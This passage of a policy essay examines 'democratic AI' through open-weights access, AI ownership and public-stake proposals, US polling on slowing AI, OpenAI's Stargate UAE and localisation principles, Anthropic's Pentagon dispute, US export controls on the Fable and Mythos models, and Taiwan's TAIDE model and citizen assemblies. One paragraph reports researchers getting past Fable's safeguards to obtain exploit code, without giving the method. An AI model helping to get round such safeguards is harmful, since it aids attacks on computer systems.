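*Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the strongest open-weights models are Chinese, so in mid-2026 a ministry that wanted more independence had to choose between the best open model and one made in a democracy. It is hard to count how many ministries have made this choice, because one download can serve a whole government and people can pass on copies that nobody records. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. If that continues, poorer countries will have fewer ways to gain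 control over AI, whatever the signatories of the open-weights letter or the Indian charter hope for.

### Who owns the gains

Widespread use of AI doesn't spread the profits from it, partly because most users pay nothing. The Decoder reports that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users subscribe and that OpenAI hopes to earn roughly $110 billion from the rest by 2030, much of it probably from advertising. Advertisers pay far more to reach Americans than people elsewhere. The image-sharing site Pinterest, for example, earns an average of $7.64 from each American user and 21 cents from each user elsewhere. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* reported 100 million weekly users in India, but they probably bring in much less money than a smaller number of Americans would.

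Profit figures don't measure what free users gain. A student in Lucknow who gets free tutoring from an AI may benefit more than a shareholder does. But she has no claim on OpenAI's earnings, and if the company raises its prices or adds advertisements to her lessons, the extra money goes to its owners.

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it and OpenAI's non-profit foundation about 26%, with staff and other investors holding the rest. Selling shares on the stock market, as Anthropic has prepared to do, would widen ownership of such companies, but mainly among people who already have money to invest.

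In mid-2026 OpenAI suggested giving the public a share directly. According to Kahn, it discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, and other leading AI companies would contribute similar stakes to a fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the stake at 1% to 5% and says the talks with the White House had gone on for more than a year. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed making companies give up as much as 50%.

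The size of the stake greatly affects how much each person would receive. Suppose the leading AI companies were worth $10 trillion in total. A 5% stake would be worth $500 billion, or about $1,470 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each person would receive about $59. A 50% stake would pay about $590, still less than the $1,000 that Alaska paid each resident in 2025. A 5% stake would bring ordinary people substantial gains only if the companies' value rose enormously.

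Kahn thinks OpenAI may also want to improve its relations with the government and head off Sanders's plan. A government that owned part of the companies would have a financial reason to go easy on them, as European governments may with their own developers. The fund would share the profits with many more people, but only Americans, although more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English. Under the "windfall clause" that Seger and colleagues discussed, a company could promise the money to people anywhere.

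### Five countries compared

Use, control and profit are spread very differently across countries. In this table the figures for use are Microsoft's and those for computing power are Epoch AI's:

| Country | Income and political system | Working-age people using AI | Control | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rich, democracy | 31.3% | About three-quarters of computing power, most frontier labs | Home of most leading companies |
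| United Arab Emirates | Rich, autocracy | 70.1% | Data centres that depend on foreign chips | State funds invest in American AI companies |
| China | Middle-income, autocracy | 16.4%, probably too low | About 15% of computing power, the strongest open-weights models | Home of the main rivals to the American companies |
| India | Lower-middle-income, competitive elections but an autocracy to V-Dem | 17.6% | No frontier lab | Many users, few owners |
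| Senegal | Lower-middle-income, democracy | 13.9% | No frontier lab | Very little |

Access to AI seems to follow a country's income much more than its political system. People in the United Arab Emirates, which holds no multiparty elections, are five times as likely to use AI as people in Senegal, where voters put the opposition in power in 2024. In rich democracies, the share of people who use AI ranges at least from 22.5% in Japan to 48.6% in Norway. In the Gulf monarchies, it ranges from 21.1% in Kuwait to 70.1% in the Emirates. Poorer countries vary too. Vietnam, a one-party state, is at 26.5%, ahead of the Philippines at 20.1%, while Cambodia, also an autocracy, has the lowest share of all. A few countries can't settle the question, but nothing here suggests that democracies spread AI more widely among their own people.

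Wealth and democracy are not enough to give a country control of AI hardware. Germany and Japan are rich democracies but have little of it, while China, which is poorer and autocratic, has more than either. The size of a country's technology companies and whether its government treats AI as a national priority probably matter more.

### Majorities for slowing down

Most Americans don't seem to want AI quickly, though companies that promise to put it in everyone's hands usually assume that people do. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll of American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. Of those polled, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About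 half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% said they would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

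The general direction of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages. More people want a pause than want immediate regulation, which is odd because a pause on a whole industry would almost certainly need a law. Some of the 63% may mainly object to data centres near their homes. The Quinnipiac question mentions only a vague downside, and people might answer differently if they had to choose between safety standards and an earlier cancer treatment. Still, majorities in all three polls favoured more caution, even though the questions differed.

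Austin quotes Altman as saying that people should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and objects that nobody elected him to make that choice. She also objects to how the decisions are made. In late September the heads of the frontier labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and three labs are setting up a joint standards body that, unlike the brokers' organisation it is modelled on, has no public regulator overseeing it.

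Americans elected President Trump, who opposes slowing down AI, and representatives don't have to follow every poll. But an election covers dozens of issues at once, and 67% of the adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how he was handling AI.

If Congress did what these majorities ask, democratic input would probably reduce distribution, a conflict that Seger and colleagues foresaw. People could keep using today's models during a pause, but better ones would be delayed. A halt to building data centres would also make computing power scarcer, and companies would probably restrict free accounts before paid ones. Many of the people who depend on free accounts live in countries like India and Senegal and cannot vote for members of Congress.

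Those people might well have voted differently. Microsoft cites research that found strongly positive attitudes to AI in Thailand and Turkey, so a majority in one country could slow the spread of something that majorities elsewhere want. An American pause wouldn't bind Chinese developers. If they kept publishing model weights, people abroad would still have new models to use, but fewer of those models would come from a democracy.

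## Two cases: the Emirates, and Anthropic against Washington

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, was the first partner in OpenAI's programme for spreading democratic AI. Nine months later, the American government declared Anthropic a national security risk after the company cited democratic values in refusing a term in a military contract. In each case, at least two of the four senses of "democratic AI" conflicted.

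### Stargate UAE

In *Introducing Stargate UAE* (May 2025), OpenAI announced a cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi that would draw one gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. OpenAI called the programme "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". It said the Emirates would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide, and that the site could serve up to half the world's population.

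OpenAI's partners were the American companies Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, Japan's SoftBank, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, was the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 leads the consortium, and the cluster is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, the largest of its kind outside the United States.

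President Trump attended the unveiling, the American and Emirati governments agreed on a technology framework, and OpenAI thanked Trump for making the deal possible. In return, the Emirates would invest in Stargate's American sites, in addition to the $1.4 trillion they had already promised to invest in the United States.

The Emirati public had no comparable part in it. Citizens elect only half the members of an advisory council, and the rulers choose which of them may vote. About nine in ten residents are foreigners and cannot vote.

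### An Emirati ChatGPT

On 6 February 2026 a news report said that OpenAI was preparing a version of ChatGPT tuned to Emirati rules on speech, under which mocking the state or its rulers online is a crime. On the same day OpenAI published its principles for localisation. They do not mention the Emirates, and the only pilot they name is a ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum.

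Under the principles, localisation may change ChatGPT's language and tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to omit something, each affected answer must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why, without revealing the omitted content. Answers must also disclose anything OpenAI adds.

The rule on balance is hard to reconcile with the rule on omissions. Suppose a woman in Dubai asks ChatGPT how well the government has handled housing. If ChatGPT lists the achievements and adds a notice that the law forced it to remove criticism of officials, the balance of facts has changed. She at least knows that criticism exists, which she would not learn from a chatbot that censored silently. Google put similar notices on its censored Chinese search pages from 2006, so users knew that something was missing, but the notices did not help them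 find it.

The promises of balance and disclosure also apply only to products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. The bans on persecution and mass surveillance cover every use of its models, but a ministry that built its own assistant on one might not have to show any notices. The Preamble reports that executives on the Stargate project described compiling Arabic data for public bodies and excluding "culturally or religiously sensitive" material. Such exclusions would be harder to disclose than a blocked answer, because a model cannot generate a notice about a subject that was missing from its training data.

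### The case for engagement and the case against

A week after the announcement, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued for such partnerships at a forum in Malaysia. Schwartz (2025), in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*, quotes him: "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering." Kwon was offering countries without a frontier lab a way to shape someone else's model. G42's chief technology officer, Kiril Evtimov, thought countries would have to combine such models with cheaper open-source ones, and said the result was "probably as sovereign as it will get".

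In Kwon's metaphor, governments do the steering. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had defined democratic AI as AI that people would be free to direct and that governments would not use to amass control. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told The Preamble that one cannot "conflate governments and humans". She argued that supplying AI to a government that does not protect free expression helps that government consolidate its control.

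The Preamble adds that the Emirates already use facial recognition and tools for monitoring critics, and cites research that found less unrest in cities after they adopted AI surveillance. That research concerns surveillance systems rather than chatbots, so it is more relevant to the other systems the campus might run. OpenAI's rules cover its own models but would not stop G42 from running surveillance software on the other four gigawatts.

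Some Americans who take a hard line on China had a different objection. They saw the deal as a risk to national security. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied that the investment was "hugely beneficial for the United States". Neither argument depends on whether the deal made anyone in the Emirates freer.

The case for engagement is strongest if residents would otherwise have had no ChatGPT, or only a censored rival. But many were already using the ordinary version, and OpenAI said in November 2025 that its Emirati users had tripled in a year. For them, a version tuned to local speech rules would be worse. If the government had been about to block ChatGPT, a restricted version with honest notices might have been the best outcome available, but OpenAI does not appear to have said that it faced such a threat.

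### What OpenAI has delivered

OpenAI's main changes for Emirati customers so far concern where it processes data, and they do not alter ChatGPT's answers. Since November 2025, companies and universities have been able to store their conversations in the UAE. Customers for local storage include G42, the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and several universities. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* reports that customers can now also have the model run in the country, an option OpenAI otherwise offers only in the United States and Europe. This option works only with an older model, GPT-5.2, and some functions, such as logging in, may still run abroad.

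Banks and hospitals often need this kind of guarantee, but it could make matters worse for a student writing about the rights of migrant workers, because her conversations would be on machines that the Emirati authorities can reach. OpenAI does not appear to have released an Emirati version of ChatGPT to the public, so nobody can yet test whether it follows the February principles.

In September 2026, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), said the Emirates were quietly changing the plan for the five-gigawatt campus after Iranian attacks. Iran had named the site as a target, according to Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, and the new plan was to replace it with smaller, hardened sites across the country. In mid-November, a press release in IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus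 Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), still described the first 200 megawatts as due by the end of the year.

The commercial ties have grown anyway. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, describes new agreements with the Abu Dhabi government, energy companies and state investors, and reports that funds in the region were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If they invest, OpenAI would be enforcing its rules against a government that is both a customer and a source of capital.

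### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over who may limit an elected government's use of AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human.

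In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can now assemble them into a picture of anybody's life. He thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because today's AI is too unreliable for them, but he accepted that they might one day be critical to national defence.

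The democratic argument therefore applies mostly to surveillance, and even there it covers only people in the United States. Amodei supported lawful intelligence work abroad, so the surveillance limit would not protect a Canadian whose messages an American agency collected.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it didn't, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. He refused the terms and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

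On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

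NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was therefore less about any planned operation than about who had the right to rule one out. Anthropic also had only weak means of enforcing its limits. It relied on contract terms, and once the Pentagon had a model, the company could not see what officials asked it or switch the model off.

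### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the ban in March. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her as saying that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude".

In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by an under secretary, Emil Michael, who complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin also noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new model for cybersecurity.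 She found that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

In September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law, which dates from 2018 and defines supply chain risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarises the two-to-one ruling. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever their motive. Anthropic cannot alter a model the Pentagon already has, but it shapes each new version in training, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

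The Pentagon also had reason for doubt because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object. But a commander could reasonably worry about a supplier that asks such questions, even if it never acts on them.

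Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the court in October to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

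The judges in Washington said they did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower law in her case, so the two rulings are compatible. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, but the wider campaign against the company was illegal.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody, while its other models stayed available.

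The order was a letter to one company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented extension of export controls, which usually cover goods such as chips and weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the letter. Reuters obtained a copy, and *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. But the ban also covered allies, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, so Danish and Japanese users lost access along with Russian ones.

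Researchers at Amazon had prompted the government's concern by finding a way around Fable's safeguards, which they used to get Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If that is right, the order did not keep the technique from anyone. But the government did not have to rely on that example alone. Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, which is a reason to worry about any weakness in the safeguards on Fable, its public counterpart.

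Washington let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the licence requirement altogether on 30 June. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks a larger number of harmless requests. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its strongest models and computing power for their research. On the day of the order, it had said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law, but the two sides settled the matter privately.

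Kahn found that companies abroad, especially in Europe, now thought it unwise to rely on American models for anything essential. Ng (2026), in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, blames both Anthropic and the government. Anthropic had secretly weakened Fable's answers for people researching language models, and did so openly only after protests. The government then showed that it could cut off whole countries. Ng expects both episodes to push other nations towards open-source models.

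Hosting an American model at home would not have helped, because the order also covered transfers inside a foreign country. If Washington issued a similar order for OpenAI's models, copies running in Abu Dhabi could need a licence too. In May 2025 the American government supported a huge AI site in a closed autocracy, and in June 2026 it withdrew models from the citizens of its democratic allies. The companies and the dangers were different, but the other country's form of government did not decide the outcome in either case.

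### The cases against the four senses

| Sense | Stargate UAE | Claude and the Pentagon | Fable and Mythos, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic provenance | Mixed: American models, but an Emirati site and lead partner | Yes | Yes |
| Democratic values in behaviour | Unknown: OpenAI has promised balance but allows legal omissions | Partly: the limits protect Americans from surveillance, but by contract | Not at issue: the dispute was about hacking |
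| Democratic input | None from residents, indirect from Americans through their government | Indirect on the government's side, none on the company's | Indirect, through an elected government's unpublished order |
| Wide distribution | Very wide use, but little control for users | Narrower, because of the federal ban | None for 18 days |

The Emirates do best on wide distribution, since they lead Microsoft's ranking of countries by AI use. They already led it before any Stargate computer was running, so little of that lead can be due to the project. The state and companies close to it got most of the control and profit that came with the deal.

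Anthropic's models have the clearest democratic provenance, but that provenance made them less dependable for foreigners because it let Lutnick act against them. Democratic input does not explain the result well either. An elected government made both decisions against Anthropic, but no legislature voted on either, and the public could not read the June order when it took effect.

### Who speaks for a democracy

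Trump's side argues that voters chose the president and the constitution makes him commander-in-chief. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes acting attorney general Todd Blanche as saying that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. If the head of another AI company refused to let the army use its model to defend a small ally because he disapproved of the war, many of Anthropic's supporters would probably also say that the decision was not his to make.

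Amodei accepts that the department makes military decisions and may choose other contractors. But he argues that some uses of AI would undermine the democracy the army defends, and that his company need not take part in them. In a liberal democracy, citizens and companies are free to criticise the government and to decline its business. If officials can ruin a supplier that refuses, they can get by threat what Congress might not give them. The Pentagon's promise to keep to lawful uses is also less reassuring where the law has gaps, as Amodei says it does on surveillance.

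The company's claim to be free to turn down a contract is stronger than any claim to represent the public, because Anthropic doesn't need a mandate to refuse work. But when it decides which military uses are compatible with democratic values, it is giving an opinion that most Americans might reject, and nobody elected it to settle the question.

On this view, the two sides conflict directly over only part of the dispute. The government may refuse to buy, and the company may generally refuse to sell. Punishing the company's unrelated business goes further than refusing to buy, and Lin found it unlawful. Whether the government should use AI for mass surveillance at all is a separate question for Congress, which is elected just as the president is. Amodei said in an interview on 28 February that Congress should set the guardrails, according to The Singju Post (2026).

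A company's refusal is a poor substitute for such a law, because the Pentagon can go elsewhere unless every capable supplier also refuses. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised these concerns. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, and voters could press their representatives to change it.

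Congress does not represent people in other democracies, though. Denmark's elected government could do little for a hospital in Copenhagen that lost access to Fable in June, unless the hospital had another model to use.

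## Taiwan: chips, models and citizen deliberation

Taiwan can claim to have democratic AI in more senses than almost any other country. V-Dem rates it a liberal democracy, and its factories make most of the chips that train frontier models. Its government pays for language models trained on Taiwanese texts, and it has asked randomly chosen citizens how AI should handle online information. In December 2025 its legislature passed an AI law with democratic values among its principles. Each claim has some truth, but the claims support one another less than they appear to.

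### Chips from a democracy

American companies such as Nvidia design most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. In 2024 TSMC made over 90% of the world's supply of these chips, according to Global Voices. President Lai Ching-te wants to use this position to work with other democracies. A Reuters story in BusinessWorld reports that in February 2026 he urged Taiwan to look to them rather than China for trade and economic cooperation.

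Lai's opponents disagreed. As he spoke, the deputy chairman of the main opposition party, the Kuomintang, was in Beijing for a forum with the Chinese Communist Party on subjects such as AI and tourism. The deputy chairman wanted Taiwan and China to earn money from the world together and not let foreign countries exploit Taiwan. Voters could put his party in power, so democratic Taiwan might trade more with autocratic China because its people chose to.

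Taiwan also takes part in Pax Silica, an American-led group that tries to secure the supply of chips, AI and related materials and to reduce dependence on China. At its second summit, in June 2026, the American official Christopher Landau said it existed to keep these technologies "in trusted hands". Members must be trusted by the others but need not hold free elections. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar, both autocracies, signed the group's declaration in January 2026. Nine more signatories, including Germany and the European Union, joined around the time of the summit, but Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) describes Taiwan as a "non-signatory participant". Taiwan has probably not signed because few governments recognise it as a state.

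Making chips in a democracy does not make the AI that runs on them democratic, because the chips can run any model. TSMC made the Nvidia chips on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model in China, and Nvidia is supplying the OpenAI site in Abu Dhabi. If using chips made in a democracy were enough, nearly all advanced AI would count as democratic, including Chinese models that avoid questions about Tiananmen Square.

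Chips matter more as a means of control, and Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies depends on withholding them from rivals. But Taiwan's voters have little say in who gets them. Most of the buyers are American companies, and US export rules apply even to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A country that makes chips can also still depend on others for the services that run on them. *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Affairs' assessment of AI's effects on human rights, reports an early 2026 survey in which experts rated 18 risks. They put a few companies' control of computing power, data and AI services eighth.

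MediaLaws' *Taiwan's AI Basic Act* describes the idea that Taiwan's chips protect it as a "silicon shield", because the more the world relies on Taiwan, the more an attack by China would hurt everyone. If the shield works, AI helps a democracy survive. That is a good argument for making chips in Taiwan, but it would hold even if every model that ran on them were used for propaganda.

### The model that named Xi Jinping

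In October 2023 a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released an experimental model called CKIP-Llama-2-7b to the public online. When people asked who led their country, it answered "Xi Jinping". It gave the national day as 1 October, China's national day, instead of 10 October, and gave China's anthem as the national anthem. The academy took the model down on 9 October. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that the model had also described Taiwan as belonging to China.

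The model was based on Llama 2, which the American company Meta had trained mostly on English. By Meta's account, only 0.13% of the training text was Chinese. *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023) reports that, to improve the model's Chinese, the researcher trained it further on Wikipedia in traditional characters, abstracts of Taiwanese theses, and data from the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist project. The project's data consists of sample questions and answers, which teach a model how to reply to people.

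The sample questions came from mainland China, so the researcher converted them from simplified characters to the traditional ones used in Taiwan. Conversion doesn't change the meaning. A sentence that gives the national day as 1 October still gives that date, and "our country" still means the People's Republic.

The TAIDE project's convener, Lee Yuh-jye, blamed Chinese web pages that had reached the model through Llama 2, according to the Liberty Times. Those pages may have contributed, but Llama 2's training data contained very little Chinese. The converted data also better explains another odd answer, which named Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory as the model's developers. That answer probably repeated a description of some other chatbot. Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023) adds that the model drew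 partly on Atom-7B, a version of Llama 2 that others had already adapted to Chinese, so some mainland text may have come from there.

Nobody seems to have intended this. The researcher designed the model to analyse Ming and Qing history, not to answer questions about the constitution or the anthem. Still, politicians from both main parties treated it as a security problem, and a Kuomintang member said such hidden data posed a greater risk than TikTok.

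Giving the wrong national day is a mistake about which country the user lives in, not a rejection of free speech or equal rights, so the episode is weaker evidence about democratic values than the headlines implied. But training data can also pass on political opinions, as Waight and colleagues showed when they trained Llama 2 on articles that Chinese authorities had scripted.

### TAIDE

Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council had begun work on its own model, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE), six months earlier. Its two aims, according to Li's *Government Use of Copyrighted Works*, were an early lead in AI development and national security in the face of Chinese AI. According to Domino Theory, Lee, who initiated the project, had noticed that ChatGPT gave very "Chinese" answers to questions in Mandarin.

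The team takes an American open-weights model and trains it further on Taiwanese text. The first version started from Llama 2, and its further training used only local sources, such as government documents, newspapers, university materials and research papers. The team could not have built a comparable model from scratch. Lee said in 2024 that his team had 72 of the chips used for training, while Meta had used 24,000 for Llama 3 (AI Taiwan's *Applications of Taiwan's new AI dialogue engine highlighted*). Later versions started from Llama 3.1 and then from Google's Gemma 3 (the project's *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline*).

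Suitable text was scarce too. The Control Yuan, a state watchdog, criticised the government for leaving the team to gather its own data. It found that TAIDE had only 58 public-sector datasets for training, two of which were complete on the government's open-data platform. In December 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs opened a public collection of Taiwanese text, which the ministry says has grown to more than 1.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). By comparison, Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens.

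A model that learns from documents a government has selected could become that government's mouthpiece. Sovereign AI also appeals to autocracies, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang made his case for it at a summit in the Emirates. Taiwan has some protection against a model becoming a mouthpiece, because its newspapers are free to criticise the government and anyone can use another model. Lee gives choice as a reason for the project, telling a Taiwanese magazine that a country as democratic as Taiwan could not ban Chinese chatbots, but that with TAIDE "at least people have a choice".

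Lin and Fan, in *Unveiling Language-Driven Political Stances in Large Language Models*, tested whether the method had worked. In 2024 they asked eight small open-weights models 20 questions about China and its relations with Taiwan, in three languages, and judged whether each answer matched the Chinese government's position. One Chinese model often stayed neutral. The numbers of matching answers for the other seven were:

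| Model | Developed in | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAIDE-LX-7B | Taiwan | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Llama-3-Taiwan-8B | Taiwan | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Breeze-7B | Taiwan | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | United States | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2-7B | China | 11 | 15 | 9 |
| GLM-4-9B | China | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | China | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Lin and Fan conclude that most models reflect the prevailing views of the country that developed them. TAIDE, the Taiwanese state's own model, is an exception. It matched Beijing's position more often than the other two Taiwanese models and the American one, and in English it did so more often than any Chinese model in the table. Fan had built an agricultural search engine on TAIDE, so he had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

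This doesn't show that TAIDE supports Beijing. It sided with Beijing in 28 of 60 answers (47%), and choosing sides at random would give about 50%. Its answers may not have reflected any stable view on these questions. The test also had only 20 questions and covered only the first version. The team has since changed the base model twice, and it gave more weight to Taiwanese history and society in the February 2026 version. A new test would be easy to run and would be better evidence of TAIDE's present values than its name or funding.

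TAIDE now competes with much stronger models, even inside the government. PDIS's *Taiwan’s version of ChatGPT “TAIDE” downloaded over 170,000 times* suggests early interest. Schools have used TAIDE to teach Taiwanese Hokkien and English, and a bank has used it to help staff find product information. The government's TryAI platform, where more than 30 agencies can test AI tools, offers TAIDE alongside ChatGPT, Gemini and 29 other language models, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Nobody seems to have published how often officials choose TAIDE.

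### 447 citizens on a Saturday afternoon

As digital minister from 2022, Audrey Tang wanted the public to help decide how AI should behave. In May 2023 the ministry joined the Collective Intelligence Project in running alignment assemblies, and that summer it held workshops in Taipei and Tainan. In *Speech at LSE IDEAS*, late in 2023, Tang said the government was training TAIDE with "constitutional input" from public participation. Global Voices' account of TAIDE's first version mentions only the choice of texts, so it is unclear how much of this input reached the model.

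The largest of these assemblies took place online on 23 March 2024 and was about how big platforms should use AI against false information. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran it with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The organisers used the government's official number to text 200,000 random phone numbers, and got 1,760 valid replies. From these they chose people to match the population by gender, age and region. The 447 people who attended met in 44 small groups, 12 of them for people who work in the digital sector. Software managed speaking time and prompted quiet members to talk. Each group sent questions to a panel of experts.

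Fewer than one in 100 people who received the message replied, and the participants were not representative. About 88% had a college degree or more. The organisers had aimed for 53.6% of participants to need a computer or the internet for work, but 92.7% did. Nobody came from Kinmen or Matsu, the islands closest to China. The organisers weighted the survey results by gender, age and region, but that cannot correct for education.

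Participants answered the same survey before and after the discussion, and 436 completed both. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* gives the share who supported each proposal:

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear the main responsibility for reliable information | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear the main responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
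| The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI does harm | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they pass a review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

The last row is the best evidence that people reconsidered. They may have heard that disclosure could help scammers evade the algorithms, although the ministry doesn't give a reason. Unlike Colorado's deliberation, this one had no control group. The first two rows need more caution. Platforms and the government cannot both bear the main responsibility, yet at least seven in ten participants must have agreed with both statements. People seem to have approved of almost anything that sounded responsible, so support of around 85% for a proposal doesn't mean they preferred it to the alternatives.

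The groups also recommended that the public help write AI rules and penalties, and that platforms verify information and certify its source. Some asked whether citizens' representatives should take part in making policy, instead of leaving it to experts. Others asked how a government could judge what is true without suppressing free speech.

### What became law

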